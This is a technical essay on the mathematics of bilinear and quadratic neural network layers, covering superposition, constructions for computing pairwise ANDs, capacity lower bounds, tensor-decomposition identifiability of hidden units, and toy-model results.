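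A different Q would not remove the false alarm. Flipping the sign of x does not change a bias-free quadratic output, and f₂ + f₃ = −f₁, so features 2 and 3 together always produce the same value as feature 1 alone. In the last row, the three directions add up to zero, so no function of x, quadratic or not, can distinguish all three features from none.

Whether this matters depends on sparsity. If each feature is active independently 1% of the time, 99% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, and the layer handles those inputs correctly. If each is active 20% of the time, that share falls to 79%.

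### Interference under a ReLU and under a square

The ReLU unit in the table does better because the interference it receives is negative, so ReLU removes it. Removing positive interference requires a negative bias. Suppose a unit reads a feature of strength 1, and another active feature adds an unwanted 0.1. The unit ReLU(fᵀx − 0.2) returns 0 when its own feature is off. When its feature is on, it returns 0.9 with the interference and 0.8 without it. Later weights can easily correct the constant loss of 0.2.

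Squaring shrinks the error when the feature is off, from 0.1 to 0.01, but does not remove it. When the feature is on, 1.1 becomes 1.21, so a 10% error grows to 21%. In general, a small relative error δ roughly doubles, because (1 + δ)² = 1 + 2δ + δ².

The autoencoder described above rewrites each vector as a sum of 30 active features. We can roughly estimate the interference by assuming that features have random directions and that active ones have a strength of 1. Along an inactive feature, the 30 overlaps have random signs and typically add up to about √(30/512), or 0.24, in magnitude. Squaring reduces this to 0.06. Along an active feature, the read-out is typically between 0.76 and 1.24, and its square is between 0.58 and 1.54. A ReLU with a bias of −0.5 would return exactly 0 for about 98% of the inactive features. Real features are neither random nor equally strong, so their interference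 could be smaller or larger.

Squaring also makes every error positive, so the errors can't cancel when a later layer adds them up. Over 100 such inactive read-outs, the squared errors add up to about 5.9, whereas unsquared errors of random sign would largely cancel and leave about 2.4. A negative eigenvalue or a bias can subtract the average squared error, but not the variation around it.

The contrast is sharper for an AND of two features. If the features have cosine 0.1 and only the first is active, their read-outs are 1 and 0.1, so the product is 0.1. If both are active, each read-out is 1.1, so the product is 1.21. A ReLU unit that adds the two read-outs and subtracts 1.2 returns 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

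### What biases add

The false alarm in the plane arose because a bias-free layer gives the same output for x and −x. Adding biases b₁ to wᵀx and b₂ to vᵀx gives a hidden unit the linear terms b₂wᵀx + b₁vᵀx, which change sign when x does. These terms add a row and a column to the interaction matrix, raising the number of free entries from 131,328 to 131,841 for d = 512. Biases therefore hardly change the count, but they can change which inputs produce the same output.

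In the plane, a single bias is enough. Use the hidden units x₁(x₁ + 1) and x₂ · x₂, with output weights ½ and 1/6. The output is

½x₁² + ½x₁ + x₂²/6,

which agrees with ReLU(x₁) in every row of the table. A bias-free quadratic is symmetric about the origin, so it pairs f₁ with f₂ + f₃. The bias moves the centre of symmetry to (−½, 0). The combination f₂ + f₃ now shares its output with the empty input, and 0 is the right answer for both.

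The agreement holds only for strengths of exactly 0 or 1. If feature 2 alone is active, ReLU(x₁) stays at 0, but the quadratic gives 0.5 at strength 2 and 1.5 at strength 3. A bias can shift a parabola but cannot flatten any part of it, so it does not provide a threshold.

A layer without biases can get similar linear terms if its inputs share a common component. If every input has the form x = μ + z with a fixed μ, then xᵀQx contains the term 2μᵀQz, which changes sign with z. This may be one reason most of Pearce and colleagues' models did no worse without biases.

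### Overlaps in the lifted space

A bilinear layer is also a linear layer with a larger input, the matrix xxᵀ of all products xᵢxⱼ. These matrices lie in a lifted space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions, where d is the dimension of x. Some learned dictionaries, such as the bilinear autoencoders of Dooms and colleagues, use features in this space.

In the lifted space, a feature f becomes the matrix ffᵀ. If two features have cosine c, their lifted versions have cosine c², so an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.01. The lifted space also has room for many more independent directions. The three features in the plane become three directions in a three-dimensional space, with pairwise cosines of ¼. These directions are linearly independent, so some Q, in this case diag(1, −1/3), returns 1 for the first feature and 0 for the other two. The lifted versions of 2,048 features in 512 dimensions are almost always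 linearly independent too. When they are, each feature has a Q that returns exactly 1 when only that feature is present and 0 when any other feature is present by itself.

Squaring can therefore remove superposition completely for inputs with one active feature. With two, the input af₁ + bf₂ lifts to

a²f₁f₁ᵀ + b²f₂f₂ᵀ + ab(f₁f₂ᵀ + f₂f₁ᵀ).

The last term is a new direction specific to the pair. Counting every feature and every pair gives m(m + 1)/2 directions in a space of d(d + 1)/2 dimensions. For the sizes above, directions again outnumber dimensions, by 16 to 1, so the lifted space also has superposition.

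The directions of pairs also overlap more than those of single features. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni (2024), in *Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, bound these overlaps for features whose cosines are at most ε. The quadratic read-out for one pair responds to a different pair with a strength below ε if the two pairs share a feature, and below ε² if they do not. If all features have cosine 0.1 with one another, the cosines in the lifted space are:

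| Directions compared | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Two single features | 0.010 |
| A feature and a pair without it | 0.014 |
| Two pairs with no feature in common | 0.020 |
| Two pairs that share a feature | 0.109 |
| A feature and a pair that includes it | 0.141 |

Lifting therefore helps most with detecting single features. It helps much less with detecting combinations, because a read-out for "French and dog" still picks up interference of the original size from "French" alone or from "French and cat".

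### Computing every AND with shared units

The examples so far have one output, but computation in superposition involves many at once. The standard test problem is the universal AND, in which m features are each on or off, with at most s on at once. The layer must produce a vector from which fixed linear read-outs recover the AND of every pair, with error below ε on every allowed input. *Compressed Computation* (2025) uses a trainable version of this problem.

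The obvious solution gives each pair its own unit, ReLU(a + b − 1), which takes 499,500 units for 1,000 features. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, show how to share units instead:

1. Connect each unit to a random subset of the features, with weight 1.
2. Give every unit a bias of −1, so that it is positive only if at least two of its features are on.
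3. To read the AND of two features, average the units connected to both.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 units and each one connects to each feature with probability 5%. About 25 units then connect to both "French" and "dog". If only those two features are on, all 25 units return 1, so their average is 1. If "French" is on with three other features but "dog" is off, one of these units is positive only if it also connects to at least one of the other three. The average is then about 0.15 instead of 0. If "French" and "dog" are both off and the three others are on, the average is below 0.01.

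In the proof, the probability of a connection shrinks as the layer gets wider. Each pair of features still has enough units to average over, while a shrinking share of those units connects to any given third feature. For a fixed s and a large enough m, the required number of units grows only as a power of log m, multiplied by 1/ε². This bound assumes that each input feature has its own axis.

Growth rates can be misleading at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues give the width as proportional to log⁸m/ε² and note that log⁸m, with logarithms to base 2, is about 25 billion for a million features. Using one unit for each pair of features would take about 500 billion units. This is a 20-fold saving before including the constant and the error tolerance, but with ε = 0.1, the factor 1/ε² = 100 would more than cancel it.

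The layer needs more units if its inputs are already in superposition, and published figures for the number differ. The abstract of Hänni and colleagues gives m^(2/3), ignoring powers of log m, but their theorem for this case and its corollary in the appendix give √m/ε². Shi and colleagues report the theorem's figure and use the power 2/3 for a separate result about deep circuits. For a million features, √m is 1,000 and m^(2/3) is 10,000. The theorem also assumes that the designer can choose the directions of the input features, so it does not cover an arbitrary set of overlapping directions.

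The circuit result concerns a long series of logical steps, each with m values, at most s of which are on. Hänni and colleagues state that a ReLU network of width about m^(2/3)s² can imitate such a circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues describe the supporting argument as a proof sketch with draft material, so this width is the least well supported of the three.

None of these results shows that training will find the construction. However, Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide ReLU layer with random weights already makes every pairwise AND readable. That makes computation in superposition look less contrived, but it also weakens a common kind of evidence, because an analyst may find a read-out for "French and dog" in a layer even if the network never uses it.

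### Squares in place of ReLUs

A bilinear hidden unit with w = v computes a square, so any construction that uses squared activations also works in a bilinear layer. Conversely, a layer with squared activations can compute anything a bilinear layer can with at most twice as many hidden units, because every product of two read-outs is a difference of two squares. Theorems about squared activations are therefore the most relevant ones for bilinear layers, even when they do not mention them.

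Hänni and colleagues modelled their proof for random ReLU weights on the case of squares, which they state without a full proof. Suppose the weights are randomly +1 or −1, so each unit adds up the active features with random signs and squares the sum. The product of "French" and "dog" then has a coefficient of +2 in units where their signs agree and −2 where they differ. We can read their AND by negating the outputs of the second group, averaging over all the units and dividing by 2. This product contributes 1, while the other terms mostly cancel because their signs are random.

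How well the leftover products cancel depends on the number of active features. With 2,048 units, each leftover product is typically about 0.02. With four active features, the total error is typically below 0.1. With 30, there are 435 active pairs, and the error exceeds 0.5, which is too large for reliable answers. A trained layer might tolerate more active features, because it would need only some of the possible ANDs and could choose better weights than random ones.

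Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni use a different construction that also works for inputs in superposition. They place m nearly perpendicular features in r dimensions and use r² units with squared activations. These units are enough to compute every product of two coordinates, so a linear read-out can recover any quadratic function of the r coordinates. The AND of features i and j is approximately (fᵢᵀx)(fⱼᵀx), which is one such function. The hidden units add no further error, so all of the interference comes from overlaps between features in the input.

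The number of features can grow exponentially with r because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in r dimensions does. The essay's condition is m < exp(ε²r/2), where m is the number of features and ε limits the cosines between their directions. With ε = 0.1 and r = 512, this allows only about 13 features, fewer than the number of dimensions. With r = 4,096 it allows about 780 million, but the layer then needs 16.8 million units. The error also grows in proportion to s²ε, where s is the number of active features. For s = 4 and ε = 0.1, s²ε is 1.6, so the worst-case guarantee is of little use unless the overlaps are much smaller.

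Even so, the number of features grows much faster with quadratic activations than in the same researchers' ReLU construction. In a space of h dimensions, the ReLU construction handles about h^(3/2) features, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the quadratic one handles a number exponential in √h. This surprised them, since researchers do not usually expect quadratic activations to be more expressive than others. They left open whether quadratic activations have a real advantage or a better ReLU construction exists.

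### Limits that hold for every activation

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a lower bound on the number of bits any network's weights need when the architecture is fixed and the weights select the task. Each task is an ordered list of N pairwise ANDs. Weights that take up B bits can select at most 2ᴮ different tasks. Since N given ANDs can appear in N! different orders, the weights need at least about log₂(N!) bits, which grows as N log N. For 1,000 ANDs, this is about 8,530 bits.

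This argument doesn't depend on the activation function, so it applies to bilinear layers. It also holds whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition. Adler and Shavit extend it to networks that make mistakes on a fixed fraction of inputs, as long as that fraction is below half. Shi and colleagues point out that this fraction covers only inputs that turn on one of the listed pairs. On all inputs with two active features, a network that always answered "no" could be right most of the time.

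Converting bits into hidden units also requires assuming a constant number of h × h weight matrices and a constant number of bits per weight. The width h must then grow at least as fast as √(N log N). Equivalently, h units can compute at most about h²/log h features, although h dimensions can store exponentially many sparse features. For a bilinear layer with three h × h matrices and 16-bit weights, the bit count implies that computing 1,000 ANDs takes at least 14 units. The bound therefore still allows a lot of computation in superposition at this size.

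The bound is weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter. In that case, with errors allowed, the weights need a number of bits proportional to N, provided the list contains at most half of all possible pairs.

The universal AND computes N = m(m − 1)/2 ANDs with about √m units, far fewer than √N. Shi and colleagues explain that this does not break the limit on width, because the two results concern different problems. The universal AND is one fixed task, so the weights do not have to select it from a large family, and its read-outs, one for each pair, do not count towards the width. Adler and Shavit's bound likewise does not limit a network built for a single specialised function.

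For their own problem, Adler and Shavit show that a constant number of layers with about √N log N ReLU units each is enough, which nearly matches the lower bound. When most features take part in only a few ANDs, Adler and Shavit assign each AND a random group of units and send both of its inputs there. Thresholds then remove the noise, so the outputs are exact and can be used as inputs to another set of ANDs. This version allows at most two active features. For v active features, the width grows by a factor of v2ᵛ log m, and at v = 30, v2ᵛ alone exceeds 30 billion.

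The lower bound implies that parameters limit a network's capacity more directly than neurons do. Apollo Research similarly concluded that the number of small networks that can be packed into a large one depends on their total parameter count rather than their neuron count.

### What remains unproved for bilinear layers

| Result | Proved for | For bilinear layers |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting any ordered list of N ANDs takes about N log N bits of weights | Any activation | Holds |
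| r² units make every pairwise AND readable from r dimensions, with an error that grows with s²ε | Squares | Holds |
| A power of log m units is enough for all pairwise ANDs of m features that have their own axes | ReLU, with the random-weight version stated for squares | Plausible from the random-sign construction |
| A network narrower than a deep sparse circuit can imitate it | ReLU, as a proof sketch | Unproved |
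| About √N log N units per layer compute any list of N ANDs exactly | ReLU | Unproved |

The two unproved results both need a way to clean up errors between steps. Hänni and colleagues do this with a rounding function built from ReLUs, whose basic piece is 3ReLU(x − 1/3) − 3ReLU(x − 2/3). This is exactly 0 below 1/3 and exactly 1 above 2/3, so it removes any error smaller than 1/3 from a value that should be 0 or 1. A stack of bilinear layers computes a polynomial, and a polynomial that is constant on any interval is constant everywhere, so bilinear layers cannot round exactly.

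Bilinear layers can round approximately. A single layer is not enough, because a quadratic cannot be flat at both 0 and 1. Two layers with biases can compute 3x² − 2x³. The first layer outputs x² and x, and the second multiplies x² by 3 − 2x. This maps 0.1 to 0.028, 0.9 to 0.972 and 1.1 to 0.968, so an error of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.03. It handles large errors worse than the ReLU version does, mapping 2 to −4 instead of 1.

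This works for one feature at a time. In superposition, a layer would have to clean more features than it has units, so the features would share units and the leftover errors might build up. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni note that a chain of l squaring layers can compute products of up to 2ˡ features, but they expect that the constant in the error might grow quickly with the number of factors. They do not give a cleaning step for squares. Adler and Shavit use only ReLU in their constructions, though they argue that other activations could not improve much on it for the problems they study. That limits how far a bilinear network could outperform a ReLU network on these problems, but it leaves open the possibility that a bilinear network would do much worse.

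## Whether the weights supply a privileged basis

Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, so they cannot match features that overlap. The read-outs w and v of a hidden unit can point in any direction, and a layer can have many more of them than it has inputs. The small language model of Pearce and colleagues has 2,048 hidden units in each bilinear layer, or 4,096 read-outs in a 512-dimensional space. These directions are a natural place to look for features in superposition if the weights single them out.

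The hidden units form a privileged basis given the weights W, V and P, but they are no longer visible given only the bilinear tensor B.

### Hidden units before and after multiplying by P

Suppose a layer has the hidden units x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, so that Wx = (x₁, x₃) and Vx = (x₂, x₄). Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees before multiplying them gives two different units:

½(x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) and ½(x₁ − x₃)(x₂ − x₄).

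In each of these, x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ have the same coefficient, so no output matrix can separate them again. Reordering the units, swapping a unit's w and v, or rescaling them leaves the function unchanged if P is adjusted to compensate, but a general rotation does not. The hidden units are therefore a privileged basis in the same sense as the neurons of a ReLU layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that features often fail to align with a privileged basis. A privileged basis is only the minimum condition for asking whether single neurons are interpretable.

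Pearce and colleagues first define the bilinear tensor with one slice per hidden unit. They usually then multiply it by P, which sums the contributions of all the hidden units and leaves one slice per output.

Sometimes this makes the hidden units impossible to recover. If the layer's only output is x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, both pairs of units above produce it, and the interaction matrix gives no reason to prefer either. But if the layer also outputs x₁x₂ − x₃x₄, the rotated units cannot produce that second output. In a layer with two hidden units, only x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ can produce both outputs, so the tensor determines the hidden units without listing them. Studying one output at a time discards this information.

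### Eigenvectors and singular vectors

No entrywise operation singles out axes in the input space. Eigenvectors might supply a privileged basis instead, and Nema and colleagues treat them as a basis for separating a layer's functions. But the eigenvectors depend on how we measure lengths and angles.

If we measure the second input on a different scale, so that x₂ = 2z₂, the earlier hidden unit (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) becomes (x₁ + 4z₂)(3x₁ + 2z₂). Both of its read-outs return the same values as before on every input, but the top eigenvector's read-out changes from 0.76x₁ + 0.66x₂ to 0.58x₁ + 0.82z₂, which equals 0.58x₁ + 0.41x₂. Rotating the inputs would not change it. The eigenvectors are not entirely arbitrary, though, because transformers usually rescale the residual stream by its length before each layer, which is a reason to prefer one measure of length.

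The singular vectors of W, which Sharkey considered as a starting point, have the further problem that they depend on how each hidden unit's scale is split between w and v. Doubling w and halving v leaves the unit's output unchanged but alters both weight matrices. For example, if W has the rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), its top singular vector is 27 degrees from the first row. Doubling that row and halving the matching row of V reduces the angle to 7 degrees without changing the layer's function. Weight decay removes most of this freedom, because its penalty is smallest when a unit's w, v and output weights have equal lengths. The singular vectors then partly reflect how training balanced the weights. Higher-order SVD avoids this problem by starting from B, but its directions still depend on how we measure lengths and angles.

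A tensor decomposition writes B as a sum of terms that each combine one output vector with two read-outs. These factors do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The hidden units form one such decomposition, and they are a property of the function itself if no other decomposition of the same size exists.

### When the function determines the hidden units

A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the hidden units. In *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues (2025) regard this property as critical for interpretability.

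A single product is identifiable because polynomials factor uniquely. The polynomial 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂² equals (x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂), and its factors can differ only in order and scale. We can also recover these factors from the eigenvectors, which mix them. If we multiply each unit eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue's absolute value, then add and subtract the results, we get (2.52, 0.84) and (1.19, 2.38). These are multiples of v = (3, 1) and w = (1, 2), which hold the factors' coefficients.

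For a sum of R products, the best-known result is Kruskal's theorem. Let k_W be the largest number k for which every choice of k rows of W is linearly independent. Define k_V in the same way, and k_P using the columns of P. The decomposition of B is unique if

k_P + k_W + k_V ≥ 2R + 2.

In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, each of the three numbers is at most 512, so the left side is at most 1,536. With 2,048 hidden units, the right side is 4,098, so Kruskal's theorem does not guarantee that the decomposition is unique. The same is true of any layer of these dimensions with more than 767 hidden units. The decomposition may still be unique, because, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes, the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

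Results that allow rare exceptions cover many more hidden units. A decomposition is generically unique if it is unique for all weights outside a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have a unique decomposition with probability one. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2011) proves generic uniqueness for up to one sixteenth of the product of the two smaller dimensions, or 16,384 hidden units here. *Generic uniqueness conditions for the canonical polyadic decomposition and INDSCAL* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2014) lists a bound that raises this to 65,536.

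These bounds apply to the unsymmetrised tensor, but Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues showed that the function determines only the symmetrised one. A different set of 2,048 units could therefore reproduce the function without reproducing B. To rule this out, we need a theorem about partially symmetric tensors, which don't change when the two inputs are swapped.

Uniqueness theorems exist for layers in which every hidden unit is a square. Domanov and De Lathauwer prove generic uniqueness for up to 979 squares in these dimensions. *On secant defectiveness and identifiability of Segre-Veronese varieties* (2020) gives bounds that are nearly the best possible for large dimensions.

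Products of two different read-outs require a more general result. Blomenhofer and Casarotti (2023), in *Nondefectivity of invariant secant varieties*, study sums of m terms of the same kind. They prove that the set of all such sums has as many dimensions as counting parameters suggests, as long as

m ≤ D/N − N,

where D is the dimension of the whole space and N is the number of free parameters in one term. *Bronowski's conjecture and the identifiability of projective varieties* (2022) connects this property to uniqueness. Blomenhofer and Casarotti do not discuss neural networks, but the symmetrised hidden units of a bilinear layer meet the conditions of their theorem:

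- The space of symmetrised tensors has D = 512 × 131,328, or about 67.2 million dimensions.
- One hidden unit has N = 3 × 512 − 2 = 1,534 free parameters, since only the product of its three lengths matters.
- The bound is therefore about 42,300 hidden units. Above about 43,800, the layer would have more free parameters than the space has dimensions, so uniqueness would be impossible.

A layer with 2,048 hidden units is far below this limit. For almost all weights, no other set of 2,048 units computes the same function. The earlier example, in which one hidden unit and a pair gave the same polynomial, is consistent with this because the pair used more units than needed.

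### Exceptions and practical limits

Training does not choose weights at random, and it may favour the exceptions. Suppose two hidden units share the read-out w, which detects the word "not", while v₁ detects "good" and v₂ detects "bad". With output vectors p₁ and p₂, their joint contribution is

(wᵀx)[(v₁ᵀx)p₁ + (v₂ᵀx)p₂].

Replacing v₁ and v₂ with their sum and difference, and p₁ and p₂ with half their sum and half their difference, gives the same output on every input. The function therefore does not determine these two units, even though sharing a read-out in this way seems a sensible design. If the two units' read-outs for "not" differ slightly, the decomposition can be unique in theory, but the alternative units still reproduce the function almost exactly. The quadratic dictionaries of Dooms and colleagues recovered similar subspaces but different entries, which suggests that such near-ambiguity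 can matter in practice.

Spare capacity is another exception. If a function needs only 1,500 hidden units, a layer with 2,048 can split the function among its units in many ways.

Computing a decomposition is also harder than proving that it is unique. The decomposition algorithms in *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024) work for almost all tensors with up to 4n/3 terms, which is 682 for n = 512. *On uniqueness and computation of the decomposition of a tensor* (Domanov and De Lathauwer, 2018) covers terms that combine an output vector with a low-rank matrix, such as symmetrised hidden units, whose matrices have rank 2. Its generic bound allows 512 such terms here, but symmetrised units are a special case and could be among the exceptions. An analyst who has W, V and P can read the hidden units directly from them, which is a good reason to keep those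 matrices after computing B.

Usevich and colleagues prove that a deeper network has only finitely many essentially different representations if every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable under slightly stricter conditions on the number of inputs. Their networks raise each hidden unit to a power, which covers squares but not products of different read-outs, and have no attention or residual stream. For 512 inputs, 2,048 hidden units and 512 outputs, their sufficient condition requires at least the eighth power, although they note that better bounds are possible.

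### Unique but polysemantic

A bilinear layer with random initial weights satisfies the generic uniqueness theorems with probability one, so its function determines its hidden units even before training, when none of them means anything. The uniqueness of the hidden units is therefore not evidence that they are monosemantic.

Training need not change this. The shared unit (x₁ + x₃)(x₂ + x₄) from earlier has only one factorisation, but it responds to two intended pairs of features and two unintended ones. In the layers that compute every AND with random weights, each unit mixes many pairs. If those weights come from a continuous distribution and the layer has enough outputs, the layer's function determines every unit exactly. So a layer can compute in superposition and still have a unique decomposition.

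Uniqueness is more informative in signal processing, where Domanov and De Lathauwer describe tensor decomposition as a standard tool for separating mixed signals. Each unknown source corresponds to one term of the tensor, so finding the terms means finding the sources. A bilinear layer also produces one term per hidden unit, but training need not assign one feature to each unit. The theorems establish that the hidden units are real components of the function, but we need other evidence to find out what they represent.

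Some of that evidence comes from Nema and colleagues' task with two products that share an input. The active hidden units specialised in one product or the other, but the task did not require superposition. Pearce and colleagues examined eigenvectors and interactions between learned features in language models but did not score individual hidden units, so their results do not show whether the hidden units are easier or harder to interpret than the eigenvectors.

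### Opposite meanings in one hidden unit

A hidden unit adds (wᵀx)(vᵀx)p to the output, where p is its column of P. A ReLU unit can only add a positive multiple of p, but a bilinear unit adds a negative multiple whenever wᵀx and vᵀx have opposite signs, so it can use p and −p for different things.

Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors f₁ and f₂ represent "the text is in French" and "the text is in German", with strengths a and b. A hidden unit with input weights w = f₁ + f₂ and v = f₁ − f₂ and output direction p then contributes (a² − b²)p. French text moves the output along p, and German text moves it the opposite way. If both are present with equal strength, the unit contributes nothing, just as when neither is present, so this works best for features that rarely occur together. Gated layers such as SwiGLU can also move the output in opposite directions for two features, because one of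 their two factors can take either sign.

Small ReLU networks also use opposite directions. When Elhage and colleagues made features sparser, their networks first stored the additional features in opposed pairs in activation space. In a bilinear layer, however, a single hidden unit can compute both features in a pair.

Whether such a unit is polysemantic depends on how its two meanings are related. Pearce and colleagues found two output features that respond to negations such as "not". One promotes words like "good" and the other promotes words like "bad". Their directions have a cosine of −0.975, so it is reasonable to treat them as two ends of one scale. French and German could also form a scale, but not French and a picture of a dog. The cosine describes only the output directions, so it does not show that the same hidden units write both features.

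The signs of the two read-outs affect how researchers should score a hidden unit. Its value is positive when both read-outs are positive or both are negative, and negative when only one of them is negative. A description based only on the inputs with the largest positive values would miss the unit's negative values and could combine two unrelated groups of inputs.

### Whether an analyst needs a basis

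One view is that the lack of a privileged basis in the input space is an advantage. ReLU neurons have a privileged basis but are often polysemantic anyway, so researchers have still had to search for better directions. In a bilinear layer, an analyst can choose any set of feature directions and calculate their interaction coefficients exactly. Pearce and colleagues base their methods on this freedom and choose which method to use according to the features they already have.

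Some questions can be answered without choosing a basis, including how similar two networks are. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that this comparison should not depend on whether a mechanism occupies one neuron or many. Their measure, tensor similarity, is a form of cosine similarity between whole weight tensors. It equals 1 exactly when two networks compute the same function up to a positive factor. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small added patch as a 9. They then used tensor similarity to detect the change and trace it to the output for 9, without using any images.

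Even this measure involves a choice of coordinates. It averages over random inputs that vary equally in every direction, so scores below 1 depend on how we scale the inputs. It also compares functions without explaining them. We have to break the function into parts to identify the change as a response to a patch.

The opposing position is that the freedom to choose any direction leaves the analyst with the hardest part of interpretation, finding the good ones. The weights give exact coefficients for good and bad directions alike, so the analyst needs something else to tell them apart. This is usually data, as with independent component analysis or sparse autoencoders, and the result may then miss whatever the data lacks. If a sparse autoencoder is trained only on clean images, nothing in its training would lead it to learn a direction for the added patch. The analyst might then never examine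 that direction, even though the weights would give its exact coefficients.

The two positions are compatible, because an analyst can compare functions without naming their parts. But the hidden units get too little attention in both. They can usually be determined from the function alone, without any data, and they can overlap as features in superposition do, so they are worth testing as candidates alongside eigenvectors and learned dictionaries. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* does not include a comparison table for interpretability methods, because the existing methods analyse different objects.

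It may also be possible to make the hidden units more meaningful during training. Sharkey suggests adding 1 to every entry of one factor, so that the layer computes (1 + Wx) ⊙ (Vx), and penalising large values of Wx. Under a strong penalty, the layer would be almost linear, with each entry of Wx making a small adjustment to Vx. Penalising the sum of absolute values would also favour few nonzero entries. Unlike ordinary length, that sum changes when the hidden space rotates, so the penalty would further favour aligning features with hidden units. Sharkey expects a stronger penalty to allow less superposition, so training the same network at several penalty strengths would show how much of its performance depends on superposition.

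## Small networks: toy models and image classifiers

Even when a layer's function determines its hidden units, an analyst still has to find out what those units represent. This is easiest in a toy network, because the researchers choose the features and can compare the trained weights with them. Image classifiers are somewhat harder because nobody knows their features in advance, but people can view a direction in the input space as an image.

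### A quadratic network with known features

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, studied a network whose activation function is a square, which makes it a special case of a bilinear layer. Its inputs x₁ to x_N are independent features. Each has its own axis, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The target is a single number,

y = g₁x₁² + g₂x₂² + … + g_N x_N²,

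where gᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has D hidden units, fewer than there are features. Each unit squares one read-out of the input, and the output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. The target's interaction matrix has N nonzero eigenvalues and the network's has at most D, so the network cannot match the target exactly.

Let eᵢ be the list of weights that connect feature i to the D hidden units. The network's interaction coefficient for features i and j is then the dot product eᵢ·eⱼ. Ideally, this would be gᵢ for a feature with itself and 0 for every pair of different features. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i as

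Cᵢ = (eᵢ·eᵢ)² / Σⱼ (eᵢ·eⱼ)².

Capacity is the fraction of a dimension that the network gives to a feature. It is 1 if the feature's vector eᵢ is perpendicular to all the others, and is defined as 0 if the network ignores the feature. The capacities add up to at most D, the number of dimensions. For three vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each capacity is 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, for a total of 2.

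With the best constant, the average squared error is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (eᵢ·eᵢ − gᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (eᵢ·eⱼ)².

Here k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature with variance 1. It is large for features that are usually zero and occasionally strong. If a feature is active with probability p and its values when active are uniformly distributed around zero, k = 1.8/p. The first sum measures the error in each feature's own coefficient, and the second measures the unwanted interactions. An unwanted interaction causes error only when both features are active at once, so it matters relatively less as features become sparser.

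The formula makes it possible to compare two designs for six equally important features and three hidden units. One design gives three features a dimension each and ignores the rest, while the other gives all six a capacity of ½. With gᵢ = 1, the losses are:

| Chance that a feature is active | Kurtosis | Three features kept | All six sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 3 | 6 | 6 |
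| 10% | 18 | 51 | 10.7 |
| 1% | 180 | 537 | 11.9 |

The losses grow down the table partly because rarer features must be stronger when they occur to keep a variance of 1. Sharing dimensions works worse than not sharing them when features are common, but far better when they are rare. Scherlis and colleagues prove that when the features' kurtosis is below 3, the best network gives each feature either a whole dimension or none.

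Above 3, the outcome also depends on importance. Suppose features are active 10% of the time, five of them have importance 1, and the importance of the sixth varies. By their formulas, the network ignores the sixth feature if its importance is below about 0.18 and gives it a whole dimension above about 2.1. In between, the sixth feature shares dimensions with the others. This happens because training moves capacity to wherever it reduces the loss most, so features share only when giving any of them a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally.

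Networks trained with six features and three hidden units followed the predicted pattern. The pattern kept the same general shape when ReLU or GELU replaced the square in both the network and the target. A threshold is therefore not necessary for superposition, since a purely quadratic layer also packs in more features than it has hidden units if the features are sparse enough.

### Eigenvectors of the shared solution

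Eigendecomposition cannot recover the features from such a network. When all the features share dimensions, the best weight matrix has equal singular values, so the nonzero eigenvalues of the interaction matrix are also equal. Every direction in the subspace spanned by the corresponding eigenvectors is then an eigenvector.

For features that are active 10% of the time, the six-feature network has three eigenvalues of 1.79 and three of 0. One optimal arrangement places the vectors eᵢ along the six long diagonals of an icosahedron, which gives each feature an interaction coefficient of 0.89 with itself and of 0.40 or −0.40 with every other feature. Because the three nonzero eigenvalues are equal, any three perpendicular directions in their three-dimensional subspace are valid eigenvectors. Each of these directions is at least 45 degrees from every feature, because a capacity of ½ means only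 half of a feature's squared length lies in that subspace.

The hidden units do not help identify the features either. The output is the squared length of the vector of read-outs, which stays the same if we rotate that vector, so different sets of hidden units can compute the same function. By contrast, features aligned with the neurons in a ReLU network that Elhage and colleagues trained to compute absolute values.

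Scherlis and colleagues found another difference between the quadratic network and the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to store and recover features. The latter often put two features in opposite directions and kept each pair perpendicular to the others, so after a suitable rotation each neuron would represent only two features. In the quadratic network, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large group, and each of them involves many neurons under any rotation.

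However, the task is narrow. A general bilinear layer can multiply two different read-outs, subtract hidden units, and produce many outputs, which usually makes its hidden units identifiable. *Compressed Computation* also objects that the task's computation is mostly trivial, and that a hidden layer smaller than the input makes it hard to separate shared storage from shared computation.

### Sharing without a shortage of units

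*Compressed Computation* trained ReLU networks to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs (4,950 pairs), with three inputs active at a time. The standard network had 1,000 hidden units. Each input had its own axis and each AND had its own output, so only the hidden units could be in superposition.

The trained networks used every hidden unit for every AND. Each unit gave each input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, in a pattern that looked random. Any two inputs therefore divide the units into four groups, one for each combination of weights. The read-out adds the groups in which the two weights match and subtracts the groups in which they differ. With a small bias, the result is positive if both inputs are on and zero otherwise, apart from noise from the other active input. Averaging over many units reduces this noise.

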